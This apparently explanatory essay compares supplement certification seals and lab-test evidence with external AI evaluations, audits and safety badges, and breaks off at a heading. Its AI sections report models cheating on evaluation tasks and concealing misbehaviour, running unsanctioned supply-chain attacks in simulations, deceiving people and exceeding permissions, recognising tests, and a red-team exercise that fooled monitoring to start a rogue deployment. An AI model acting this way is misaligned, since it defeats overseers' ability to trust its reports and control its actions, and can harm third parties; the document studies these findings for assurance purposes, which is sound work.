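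The ban has a large gap, because NSF lets the same companies use its GMP mark on their websites, in advertisements and at trade shows. An online shopper may well see "NSF" near a product that NSF has never tested.

The other document is the seller's own certificate of analysis. It can be useful if it names the laboratory and gives the lot number on the bottle, the amounts found and the limits. But the seller usually decides what the laboratory tests for, whereas the certifier decides under the strict programmes. A report that a powder contains 24 grams of protein per serving may be accurate but omit lead because nobody asked the laboratory to measure it.

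### What the seals leave out

A seal from any of the six programmes does not mean the supplement works. USP checks that a tablet releases its ingredients, but says its programme does not comprehensively address efficacy. A melatonin tablet can contain the stated dose and dissolve properly whether or not it helps anyone sleep.

Empowered By Evidence is the only one of the ten certifications in NatMed Pro's comparison that requires specific evidence of clinical benefit, namely at least one well-designed randomised controlled trial. But it checks the product's contents by reviewing the manufacturer's own test documents, so a buyer who also wants an outside laboratory to have tested the contents would need a second certification.

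The seals are also weaker evidence of safety than shoppers might assume. USP tests for contaminants but does not assess a supplement's side effects, its interactions with medicines, or the conditions in which a person shouldn't take it. A verified herbal tablet could be free of lead and still interfere with a customer's prescription. NSF goes further by reviewing the ingredients' toxicology, but it cannot know what else a particular customer is taking.

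USADA's *Reduce Your Risk Red Flags* says that no programme can test for every prohibited substance, so even a product certified after testing for banned drugs could still contain one.

### Why sport wanted stricter seals

Athletes, unlike ordinary customers, may find out within weeks that a supplement contained a drug, because an anti-doping laboratory analyses their urine. For this one kind of impurity, the test turns a credence quality into one that buyers can discover after use. The consequences for athletes are severe, because under the rule of strict liability they answer for any prohibited substance in their bodies, however it got there.

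The amounts can be tiny. The American swimmer Madisyn Cox received a two-year suspension in 2018 after a test found 0.1 nanograms of the heart drug trimetazidine per millilitre of urine. SwimSwam's *US Anti-Doping Agency Endorses NSF Certified for Sport Program* reports that a laboratory later traced the drug to a multivitamin she had taken for seven years and had declared on doping forms. The authorities reduced the suspension, but Cox had already missed the summer season. The multivitamin had no NSF certification, though it was said to be "batch tested". A buyer can't tell from that phrase who tested the batch or what they looked for.

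USADA's *Case Studies and Arbitration Decisions* describes Abby Raymond, a weightlifter who was 14 when a family friend offered her supplements from his own company. Her father raised the anti-doping rules, and the friend assured him that the products were safe. She tested positive for ostarine, a muscle-building drug, and an investigation found that one of the supplements was contaminated. The friend's assurance, even if sincere, was a first-party statement that she had no way to check.

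The review *Prevalence of adulteration in dietary supplements and recommendations for safe supplement practices* reports studies in which 14 to 50% of samples contained anabolic agents or other prohibited substances. Athletes and their employers therefore have a strong reason to pay for a better check. According to NSF's *Certified for Sport® Program*, clubs in Major League Baseball, the National Hockey League and the Canadian Football League may provide or recommend only products with NSF's sport certification.

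Sports bodies can also judge certifiers in ways shoppers cannot. In 2018, USADA, Major League Baseball, its players' association and others published criteria for certification programmes. They asked for accredited certifiers and laboratories, freedom from conflicts of interest, rigorous tests for performance-enhancing drugs and, according to earlier USADA guidance, certification to NSF/ANSI 173. USADA decided at the time that NSF Certified for Sport came closest to meeting these criteria.

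In 2026, after athletes asked for a wider choice of products, USADA reviewed the field again and added four programmes: Informed Sport, BSCG Drug Free, Eurofins Clean Sport and TruShield. USADA says that all five programmes meet the "core intent" of the 2018 criteria in different ways, which is a looser test than the named standard. It prefers programmes that test every lot, but will accept one that clearly identifies the lots it has certified. The certifier must also keep samples and records for investigators to examine if an athlete blames a certified product.

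This history explains why sport seals focus on banned substances. Sports authorities punish athletes for taking banned substances, not for taking weak supplements, so it makes sense that Informed Sport tests each batch for drugs but doesn't check the label's claims. Pressure from sport has probably done much less to protect ordinary customers from lead or weak doses, except where the sport programme builds on a general certification programme, as NSF's does.

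### Marks on lots that nobody certified

USADA says that no athlete has ever tested positive because of a product certified by one of the five programmes. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because USADA recommends only programmes with a clean record. A contaminated product also stays off that record unless the athlete can show that the drug came from it, which is often difficult. The claim also covers only banned drugs.

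Most documented failures involve real marks on lots the certifier never approved. The best-known case began in July 2023, when the 18-year-old sprinter Issamade Asinga tested positive for GW1516, a banned metabolic drug. He had been eating Recovery Gummies that Gatorade gave him at an awards event, and the label carried the NSF Certified for Sport logo. An NSF manager later testified that NSF had not tested that lot or authorised the logo.

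The Court of Arbitration for Sport's award in *CAS 2024/A/10658 Issamade Asinga v. World Athletics (WA)* sets out how this happened. In September 2022 a contract manufacturer, Better Nutritionals, made enough gummies for 20,000 jars. PepsiCo, which owns Gatorade, wanted 7,500 jars quickly, without the NSF logo, and asked for the logo on the other 12,500 once the product had clearance. The factory labelled the 12,500 before NSF had decided. On 17 October NSF certified a lot from that day's production, but the lot number was not the one on Asinga's jar.

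Whether the gummies caused the positive test is a separate question. Asinga sent in two opened jars, one of which had belonged to another athlete, and a laboratory found GW1516 in both. In the first jar, the concentration was far higher on the surface of the gummies than inside, which is hard to explain by a contaminated ingredient in the mix. A sealed jar from the same lot contained none. The arbitrators found that contamination at the factory was not more likely than not. The case is therefore not evidence that NSF passed a contaminated product, but it does show that a factory with an NSF GMP certificate and a recent successful audit could send out thousands of jars with a mark they had not earned.

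NSF issued a public notice against Gatorade on 4 June 2024, as Westfair Online reported, about twenty months after the factory applied the labels. It has published similar notices about smaller companies. *dotFIT, LLC* (2024) concerns one lot of an antioxidant, and *BioSteel Sports Nutrition Inc* (2024) concerns one lot of a drink mix. *Biobest Services LLC DBA Biobest Wellness* (2025) concerns a company that was still advertising a joint supplement with the sport mark on its website and Facebook page after its certification had ended. These notices are about misuse of the mark, not contamination. NSF can also cancel a company's contract or take legal action, according to Nutritional Outlook, which counted 11 announced cases of misuse in part of one earlier year.

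USADA's *Athlete Advisory* tells athletes to look up a product and its lot number in the certifier's database before using it, rather than rely on the logo. An athlete who did this with Asinga's jar would have found no match.

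## What independent tests find in supplements

Academics, magazines and rival companies regularly buy supplements as a customer would and send them to a laboratory. They often find products that don't match their labels. Such tests are needed to find out whether products with a seal are better than the rest, because certifiers' lists of approved products can't show this. However, testers have seldom compared products with and without a seal side by side.

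Independent tests find three kinds of failures. A product may contain the wrong dose of an ingredient on its label, or none of it. It may contain something harmful that got in by accident, such as lead from soil or bacteria from a factory. Or someone may have added a drug or a cheap substitute on purpose.

### Wrong doses

For *Presence and Quantity of Botanical Ingredients With Purported Performance-Enhancing Properties* (2023), Cohen, Avula and colleagues bought 63 sports supplements online and analysed the 57 whose labels listed one of five plant ingredients. They used liquid chromatography, which separates the compounds in a sample, and mass spectrometry, which identifies each compound by its mass. They could not detect the listed ingredient in 23 of the products (40%), and only six (11%) contained within 10% of the amount on the label.

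The 11% somewhat understates accuracy, because the paper gives no labelled dose to compare for 19 of the 57 products. Of the other 38, 16% were accurate. The 40% depends heavily on which ingredients the researchers chose. All 21 products listing methylliberine, a stimulant similar to caffeine, contained it, usually in a larger dose than the label stated. All 13 products listing an extract of the plant *Rauwolfia vomitoria* failed a strict test, which required the laboratory to detect five of the plant's usual compounds.

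For *Analysis of Select Dietary Supplement Products* (2022), Crawford, Avula and colleagues searched Amazon for "immune" in May 2021 and bought the first 30 featured supplements with at least four stars. In laboratory tests, they found that 17 had inaccurate labels. Thirteen lacked at least one listed ingredient, and nine contained something the label omitted. The researchers did not measure doses, and their method could not detect minerals, vitamin D or probiotics. They counted two products as accurate although the laboratory could not test for any of their ingredients, so the number of inaccurate labels may well be higher.

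The same team found more errors in weight-loss products. *Label Accuracy of Weight Loss Dietary Supplements Marketed Online With Military Discounts* (Crawford, Avula and colleagues, 2024) reported inaccurate labels on 25 of 30 products. *Label Accuracy and Quality of Select Weight-Loss Dietary Supplements* (Crawford, Lindsey and colleagues, 2024) reported inaccurate labels on 36 of 44 products from shops on or near US military bases.

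Ordinary vitamins fail tests too. ConsumerLab (2026) reported in March that seven of the 22 multivitamins it had selected failed its tests. Sherman (2026), in *NOW’s testing of vitamin C gummies on Amazon returns ‘deeply disappointing results’*, describes how NOW, a supplement maker, bought two samples from each of 25 brands and had both its own laboratory and an outside one analyse them. Twelve brands had almost no vitamin C, and another four would probably fall below the labelled dose before their expiry date. NOW sells competing products and picked these brands because it suspected their labels, so the result is weak evidence about other gummies.

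SuppCo, a company that was launching its own certification programme, tested creatine gummies from six popular brands. Four had virtually no creatine, Small (2026) reports in *Half of Top-Selling Supplements Don’t Contain What’s on the Label*. SuppCo orders its samples anonymously from the brands' own websites, according to *SuppCo launches certification to verify actives in dietary supplements* (NutraIngredients, 2026).

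How much a wrong dose matters depends on the ingredient. A 2013 study found vitamin D pills that were too weak or too strong. A Dr MacKay, giving the industry's view in NutraIngredients-USA's *Vitamin D content of supplements ‘varies widely’, says new analysis*, argued that this meant a 1,000-unit pill would contain between 500 and 1,350 units, and that this range raised no safety concern. This seems fair for vitamin D, but less so for L-dopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that also occurs in plants. In *Quality assessment of “naturally occurring” high-percentage L-dopa commercial products* (2025), one of four supplements sold in Italy had about half the labelled amount, and another had about one and a half times the labelled amount.

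Supplements of melatonin, a hormone people take to help them sleep, also vary widely in strength. *Circadian Rhythms Disrupted by Light at Night and Mistimed Food Intake* describes a 2017 study of 31 melatonin supplements, in which the strongest contained several times its labelled dose and 26% also contained serotonin. That review reports that the weakest contained 83% of its labelled dose. But *Pharmacological Approach to Sleep Disturbances in Autism Spectrum Disorders with Psychiatric Comorbidities*, apparently describing the same study, reports that the weakest contained 83% less than its labelled dose, or about a sixth of it.

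### Lead and other accidental contamination

Contaminants can come from crops, water, machinery or another product made on the same line. For example, ConsumerLab's *365 Whole Foods Market Ashwagandha Recalled Due to Salmonella Risk* (2026) reports that Vitality Works recalled one lot of ashwagandha capsules on 30 October 2026 because of possible Salmonella. Lead is harder to deal with because plants absorb some of it from the soil, and no maker can remove it all.

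Consumer Reports' *Protein Powders and Shakes Contain High Levels of Lead* (2025) reports tests of 23 popular products. The magazine's staff bought them anonymously over three months and averaged the results for two to four production lots of each. Many academic studies test only one sample per product. Every product had at least as much protein as its label claimed. But in more than two-thirds, one serving contained more lead than the 0.5 micrograms that the magazine's experts consider acceptable per day. Plant-based products averaged nine times as much lead as dairy-based ones.

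Whether these products count as contaminated depends on whose limit you use. The magazine took its limit of 0.5 micrograms of lead from a Californian law because it was the most protective standard available. NSF allows 10 micrograms a day. The product with the most lead, Naked Nutrition's Vegan Mass Gainer, had 7.7 micrograms per serving, so none of the 23 would exceed NSF's limit at one serving a day. The European Union's limit is a concentration of 3,000 parts per billion, which would allow more than 900 micrograms in one 315-gram serving of the Mass Gainer. Pieter Cohen, the physician who led the sports botanicals study, calls this "a crazy limit" in Consumer Reports' *Answering Your FAQs*.

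The FDA has no limit for lead in supplements, but it publishes a reference level of 8.8 micrograms a day from everything a person eats and drinks. American adults already get up to 5.3 micrograms a day on average from food. Two of the 23 products, the Mass Gainer and Huel's Black Edition, would each take them over that level with one serving a day. This comparison seems more useful than the others because it counts the rest of the diet, though no amount of lead is known to be safe.

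Jeff Ventura of the Council for Responsible Nutrition, a supplement trade group, objected that exceeding Consumer Reports' own threshold is not the same as exceeding a government safety limit, and is not evidence of risk. The first point is correct, but mainly because the government has not set one. Several makers said that lead occurs naturally and is hard to avoid in plants, and some said their own tests had found less. Consumer Reports replied that lead levels may differ between lots, and that some makers who reported no detectable lead had used less sensitive methods.

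Surveys in other countries also show that whether a supplement passes can depend on which limit is applied. *Assessment of Heavy Metals in Mexican Dietary Supplements* (2025) found an average lead content of about 2 milligrams per kilogram, twice the USP limit that the study used but below the European one. Some surveys find little cause for concern. In *Evaluation of the Elemental Composition of Dietary Supplements Containing Iron* (2025), a study of Polish products, the highest cadmium level was well under half the legal maximum.

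### Drugs added on purpose

Hidden prescription drugs are probably the most dangerous failure, because customers may take them with medicines that interact badly. In *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements*, Tucker, Fischer and colleagues (2018) counted the adulterated products in an FDA database for 2007 to 2016, but did no laboratory work themselves. They merged warnings about the same product less than six months apart, which left 776 entries. In 757 of these, the label did not declare the drug.

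Most of the products promised a quick, noticeable effect. Of 353 sexual enhancement products, 287 contained sildenafil, the active ingredient in Viagra, or a close chemical relative. Of 317 weight-loss products, 269 contained sibutramine, a drug withdrawn from the US market in 2010 because of heart risks. Because these drugs produce the effect customers are paying for, Tucker and colleagues conclude that the adulteration is not accidental.

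The 776 entries do not give a rate of adulteration for the market, because the database omits products that the FDA tested and found clean, and the agency looks where it expects problems, for example in mail from abroad. The totals also depend on enforcement. A single recall in 2009 covered 66 muscle-building products, and few others appeared after 2010. *Adulteration of Brain Health (Cognitive, Mood, and Sleep Enhancement) Food Supplements* counts 1,967 products from 2007 to 2023, but it uses a broader FDA database on health fraud, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

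Geyer and colleagues published the best-known survey of hidden steroids in 2004. They tested 634 supplements from 13 countries, all ordinary products such as vitamins, minerals, creatine and protein. According to *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays as a Detection Method for Designer Androgens*, mass spectrometry found undeclared androgens (male sex hormones and related substances) in 15% of them. Most of these androgens were prohormones, which the body converts into active hormones.

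Some of these cases could be accidents, since traces of one product can get into the next on a shared production line. The amount found can help identify accidental contamination. *Intended or Unintended Doping?* lists a Czech study that found 0.022 milligrams of the steroid nandrolone per kilogram in a protein powder, or about one microgram in a 50-gram serving. A maker adding nandrolone to help customers build muscle would presumably use much more.

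Cohen and colleagues found FDA-prohibited substances in seven of the 57 products they tested, but four of the seven listed them on the label. A buyer who recognised the names could have avoided those four without a laboratory test.

Adulteration can also mean replacing an expensive ingredient with a cheap one. One of the weight-loss products that Crawford's team bought online contained safflower instead of the saffron listed on its label. Three of the immune products contained undeclared black rice, which the team treated as adulteration of the elderberry extract.

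### Why the failure rates cannot be averaged

These studies can't reliably be combined into one failure rate for supplements, because the researchers chose their products in different ways and counted different things as failures.

| Source | How the testers chose products | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Listed one of five sports botanicals | Listed ingredient not detectable | 23 of 57 |
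| Crawford and colleagues, immune support | First 30 well-rated results on Amazon | Missing or undeclared ingredient | 17 of 30 |
| Crawford and colleagues, weight loss online | Up to five products from each of 12 companies | Missing or undeclared ingredient | 25 of 30 |
| Crawford and colleagues, weight loss near bases | From shops at 12 military bases | Missing or undeclared ingredient | 36 of 44 |
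| Consumer Reports | Bestselling protein products | More than 0.5 micrograms of lead per serving | Over two-thirds of 23 |
| Sherman, on NOW's tests | Brands that NOW suspected | Almost no vitamin C | 12 of 25 |
| ConsumerLab | ConsumerLab's own selection of multivitamins | Below ConsumerLab's quality standards | 7 of 22 |

An average of these rates would not describe any real market, because several of the studies deliberately chose categories with a bad reputation, and a product with 20 ingredients has more chances to fail than one with two. Many also tested a single sample, which may not represent the brand. *Prevalence of adulteration in dietary supplements and recommendations for safe supplement practices* cites a study of pre-workout powders in which caffeine ranged from 59% to 176% of the labeled amount. In all but one product, the caffeine content varied by at least 40 milligrams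 per serving within or between batches.

A few recent studies sampled more systematically. *Excessive manganese content in children's multivitamin supplements* (2026) covers all 26 available children's multivitamins found on Amazon that listed manganese, plus 26 others picked with a random number generator. *Large variability in the alkaloid content of Corydalis yanhusuo dietary supplements* (2025) covers 14 products, most of the US market for one Chinese herb. These results can fairly describe their own small markets, but not supplements in general.

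Failure rates for fish oil can differ widely even when they are reported honestly. The oil goes rancid as it reacts with oxygen. *Fishing for answers* (Cameron-Smith, Albert and Cutfield, 2015) describes a study of all 171 fish oil supplements sold over the counter in Canadian shops, half of which exceeded at least one voluntary limit for oxidation. GOED, the omega-3 industry's trade body, found far fewer failures. According to *Australian and New Zealand Fish Oil Products in 2016*, GOED's review of published analyses found that 2,171 of 2,187 products met official standards on one measure of oxidation and 2,092 of 2,117 on another.

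The disagreement is partly about laboratory technique and partly about limits. GOED argues that a common combined score for oxidation is not valid for flavoured or strongly coloured oils. *Omega-3 Long-Chain Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Content and Oxidation State*, a reply to an earlier report that New Zealand's fish oils were highly oxidised, points out that products above the industry's voluntary limits would still meet the looser Australian, British and European ones, so both sides could be right about the same bottle. GOED has an obvious interest in the answer, but readers don't have to trust its data to accept its point about limits.

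### Do products with a seal test better?

The 2013 vitamin D study by Erin LeBlanc and colleagues provides the clearest direct comparison. They bought 15 sealed bottles from 12 manufacturers at five stores in Portland, Oregon, and had a laboratory measure five pills from each by liquid chromatography. The pills contained between 52% and 135% of the expected dose. Pharmacy Times' *Potency of Vitamin D Supplements Varies Widely from Labels* reports that two-thirds of the bottles met USP's standard, which requires the pills to average 90% to 120% of the stated dose. HealthDay's *Potency of OTC Vitamin D Supplements Varies Widely* reports that only one manufacturer had USP verification, and that all five of its pills were within 10% of the expected dose.

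This is encouraging but very weak evidence, because it comes from only five pills from one company. Two-thirds of all the bottles met the standard, so an ordinary bottle picked at random would probably have met it too.

The protein powder tests allow a rougher comparison. Momentous and Vega told Consumer Reports that their products are independently tested against NSF's standards, which does not necessarily mean that NSF certified them. Momentous's plant-based powder had the fourth-highest lead level of the 23 products, while its whey powder had one of the lowest. Since the maker was the same, the protein source evidently made a large difference, which a pass under NSF's limit would not reveal.

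The cadmium results conflict with what two makers said. One serving of Vega's powder contained slightly more cadmium than NSF's daily limit of 4.1 micrograms. Vega called the finding inconsistent with its regular results. Huel said its products were well within NSF's levels, but the magazine measured 9.2 micrograms in a serving of Black Edition, more than double the limit. Huel did not answer questions about it.

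Crawford's three studies cannot compare sealed with unsealed products, because none of their 104 products had a recognised certifier's seal. The team still writes in the study of military bases that a reputable third party's seal is the only way to know that a label is accurate. That may be good advice, but their studies did not test it. Cohen gives similar advice in the University of Mississippi's *Study Finds Most Sports Supplements Inaccurately Labeled* (2023), saying that products in a few strict programmes are likely to contain what their labels claim. But Cohen's paper does not report which products had seals, and one of its authors works for NSF, which gains business when buyers distrust uncertified products.

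In the same studies, weaker signals did not guarantee accurate labels. Of the 30 weight-loss products that Crawford's team bought online, 14 had a GMP seal or mentioned GMP on the label. Only five of the 30 had accurate labels, so at least nine of those 14 were inaccurate. Of the 30 immune products, 16 had unofficial seals with phrases such as "third party tested" or "quality guaranteed". Seventeen of the 30 had inaccurate labels, including at least three of those 16. Those 17 labels were inaccurate even though Amazon had started to require certificates of analysis from supplement sellers five months before the team bought the products. The paper does not report how strictly Amazon enforced the rule.

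Even if products with a seal tested better, the programme might not be the reason. Careful makers may be more willing to apply, and simple products are easier to certify. USP bases its verification on written standards for individual ingredients, and *Dietary supplements in integrative oncology* (2026) notes that most supplement ingredients have no such standard. So a verified product is more likely to be a plain vitamin than a blend of 20 herbs, and a plain vitamin is easier to label correctly.

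Crawford's team also scored each immune product on a military checklist that covers seals as well as features such as the number of ingredients and the use of "proprietary blends" that hide individual doses. Ten of the 13 products with good scores had accurate labels, compared with three of the 17 with poor scores. No product had earned the point for a seal, so the differences in scores came entirely from the other questions. Anyone who compared sealed and unsealed products without accounting for these features could wrongly attribute differences in label accuracy to the seal.

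A seal is informative to a shopper whether certification makes products better or only attracts makers who were already careful. The difference matters more to a government or retailer that wants every maker certified. If a seal mostly reflects the kind of company that applies, requiring it of every maker would achieve little unless the tests were strict enough to catch careless makers.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing the same products before and after certification. They could also compare a maker's certified products with similar ones it has not certified, which would hold the company constant. If 90% of certified products and 70% of uncertified ones had accurate labels, a standard sample-size calculation gives about 60 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until someone does such a study, the case for trusting a strict seal rests mainly on what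 the programme requires, because there is very little evidence that products with the seal test better.

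## What AI evaluations and badges examine

A supplement certifier examines a product, a factory, or both. Outside bodies that assess AI examine a wider range of things. Some test one version of a model, while others study how a company uses its models, audit its risk management procedures, or grade what it has published. A seller can call any of these an independent assessment, so an assessor's name means little to a buyer who doesn't know what the assessor examined.

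### How far inside a tester can see

A chemist can grind up a tablet and measure what is in it. An AI evaluator usually needs the developer's help to see anything beyond the model's answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three kinds of access:

- With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.
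- With grey-box access, the evaluator also sees some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word.
- With white-box access, the evaluator sees all the internals and can train the model further to find out what it is capable of.

Black-box testing is better at finding a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. If a model writes a working computer virus, the evaluator knows it can, but a broken virus or a refusal may be due to poor prompts or a safety filter rather than a lack of skill. Developers therefore sometimes give evaluators a version without safeguards. Grey-box access makes estimates less noisy, but it can help an evaluator work out a model's size and design, which developers want to keep secret.

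Evaluators also need time and background information. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other evaluations last more than 20 working days.

Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three Access Levels. AL1, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update. AL2, grey-box access with substantial information, might suit a model significantly more capable than the last one. They suggest AL3, white-box access with comprehensive information, for still larger jumps in capability, or when the decision to release a model depends on the result. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice, and the three levels are their interpretation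 of the term.

Few evaluators have had access close to AL3. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most still had only the access of an ordinary user in December 2025.

### Tests of one model

The best-known AI evaluations test a single frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) shortly before release. The testers include Apollo Research, AISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and METR, a nonprofit. The developer usually summarises their results in its system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on AISI's and Apollo's tests of the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Together they fill about two of the card's more than 70 pages. Some system cards don't name the outside evaluators, according to Brundage and colleagues, and many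 omit details of the methods.

In METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI supplied the final version of the model, a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire. METR then used software tasks to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need.

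The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

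METR still concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgment on other test scores from OpenAI, the model's developer, and on the general trend in AI progress. This is an informed opinion, but a customer who hears only that METR evaluated the model might well imagine something closer to a laboratory result.

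METR concentrated on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. Evaluators can also test what a model tends to do, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI asked the model to complete a hacking exercise and watched whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. Other AI models simulated the surroundings, so no real system was at risk, and AISI switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and planted malicious code in simulated open-source projects. It ran supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026). AISI found that two earlier OpenAI models behaved this way less often.

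Sometimes the evaluator reviews an argument instead of testing the model. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Anthropic shared non-public material for the review. A reviewer can expose a bad argument this way, but depends heavily on the company for the facts.

These results apply to one version of a model under particular conditions. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI had disabled both models' cyber safeguards and warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

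### Why most tests have no pass mark

USP has a limit for lead, so it can fail a tablet that contains too much. AI evaluators mostly have no such limits. AISI reported its result on supply-chain attacks as a comparison with earlier models, so readers must decide whether 29.2% is tolerable.

Limits are hard to set partly because a dangerous ability is often useful too. A model that finds flaws in software can help the people who defend a network as well as those who attack it. A high score is therefore a reason for precautions, but not necessarily for keeping the model off the market. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and released them with safeguards. OpenAI itself wrote the thresholds, decided which ones each model had reached, and judged the safeguards sufficient. In ISO/IEC's terms this is a declaration,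 not a certification, even though outsiders contributed some of the evidence.

Good results can also be hard to interpret. During the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR saw the model cheat, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught these problems, it would probably also catch more serious ones. METR said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. The reason for reassurance seems weaker than the reason for worry, because a company that catches clumsy cheating may still miss careful deception. But if METR is right about later models, an evaluator can't treat fewer observed problems as a better score.

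Detailed findings are more useful to an expert than a pass mark, which doesn't show how narrowly a product passed. But a company choosing a customer-service chatbot can do little with a time horizon estimated at between 13 and 11,400 hours. Non-experts probably need someone to turn the findings into a judgement about a particular use, and at present the developer usually does this.

### METR's report on four companies

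Testing a finished model also misses some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model could cause serious harm inside the company long before its release. The risk also depends on the controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere it runs. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

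METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR investigated whether AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could start a "rogue deployment" inside these companies, meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

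METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings:

- Means: agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth.
- Motive: on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.
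- Opportunity: a METR researcher who played the part of a rogue AI at Anthropic disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes, much as they can read an AI model's reasoning.

METR concluded that in February and March 2026, agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments that would be harder to shut down to become substantially more plausible within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

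This examination went deeper than a test of one finished model, but it doesn't help a customer choose a supplier. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, and its main conclusion covers all of them together. Under the Bayes condition, a statement that applies equally to every seller can't distinguish good sellers from bad ones. The examination is probably more useful to governments and the public than to customers.

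### Certificates for procedures

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To meet it, a company must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor checks documents and interviews staff. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly follow-up audits, and covers only the activities within its stated scope. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, notes that the standard does not specify what measurements would show that a model's risks are acceptable.

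The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group for computer security, has published guidelines for similar audits of model developers, covering areas such as governance, training data and secure development. The first control requires a company to document policies for its own audits and review them at least once a year. This is sensible, but a company could meet the requirement even if its model gives bad advice.

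Nemko Digital, a commercial certifier, turns this kind of review into a mark for products that contain AI, the *AI Trust Mark*. An assessment takes four to twelve weeks, depending on the product's risk, and the mark lasts two years with annual checks. Nemko says that certification verifies that AI systems "meet the highest standards of safety, transparency, and ethical operation". Further down the same page, it says that it mainly evaluates the development process and doesn't currently test models directly, for example for bias or accuracy. The assessment also excludes full penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break into the product.

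Nemko's mark closely resembles the GMP certificate for supplement factories, except that NSF does not allow its factory mark on bottles. Nemko gives its mark to the product, although it has reviewed only the process behind the product.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is closer to a supplement seal. It combines a review of the seller's controls with repeated tests of the agent itself, such as attempts to make it break its rules. The certificate lasts a year. A paper by Brundage and colleagues cites the company's work as an example of how insurers could offer better terms for audited products. Two of the paper's authors work for the company.

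### Benchmarks and public ratings

A benchmark puts the same questions to many models, which makes them easier to compare. In February 2026, MLCommons announced an assurance programme based on AILuminate, its benchmark for how models respond to hazardous requests. Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the accounting firm KPMG support the programme. Developers would use a practice version of the test while improving a model, then run the official version to get a verified result. MLCommons planned to turn the results into a simple risk label for non-specialists.

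A label like this could give buyers the simple answer that most frontier evaluations don't provide, and it would at least be based on the model's actual responses. But a developer that practises for a test may raise its model's score more than it improves the model, so MLCommons keeps the questions private. Buyers also might not learn much about a specialised use from a general safety label. MLCommons invited companies to start referring to its risk labels when they assess suppliers, although it said in the same announcement that the programme "aims to" produce the label.

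The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gives each AI developer letter grades. A panel of outside experts bases the grades largely on public information and some companies' answers to a survey. Because the raters don't need a company's permission, they can give a bad grade to one that would never have applied for a certificate. Consumer Reports doesn't need permission either when it buys protein powder anonymously, but it can analyse the powder. A rater who reads a published safety policy can't easily tell whether the company follows it.

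| Check | What it examines | Standard | Access | Result | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests of frontier models | One model, often without safeguards | The tester's own tasks, sometimes the developer's thresholds | Mostly black-box | Scores, comparisons and a written judgement | For the version tested |
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal use of AI at four companies | METR's questions about means, motive and opportunity | Internal models and non-public information | One public report on all four | A snapshot of early 2026 |
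| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Published international standard | Documents and staff | Certificate | Usually three years, with yearly checks |
| AILuminate programme | A model's answers to set questions | MLCommons' benchmark | Black-box | Verified scores; planned risk label | Not stated |
| AI Trust Mark | The process behind a product | Nemko's criteria, based partly on ISO/IEC 42001 and EU law | Documents and procedures | Mark | Two years, with yearly checks |
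| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and its seller's controls | The underwriting company's own | Documents and tests of the agent | Certificate | One year, with repeated tests |
| AI Safety Index | Developers of frontier models | The institute's indicators and the panel's judgement | Mostly public information | Letter grades | Until the next edition |

### Four levels of assurance

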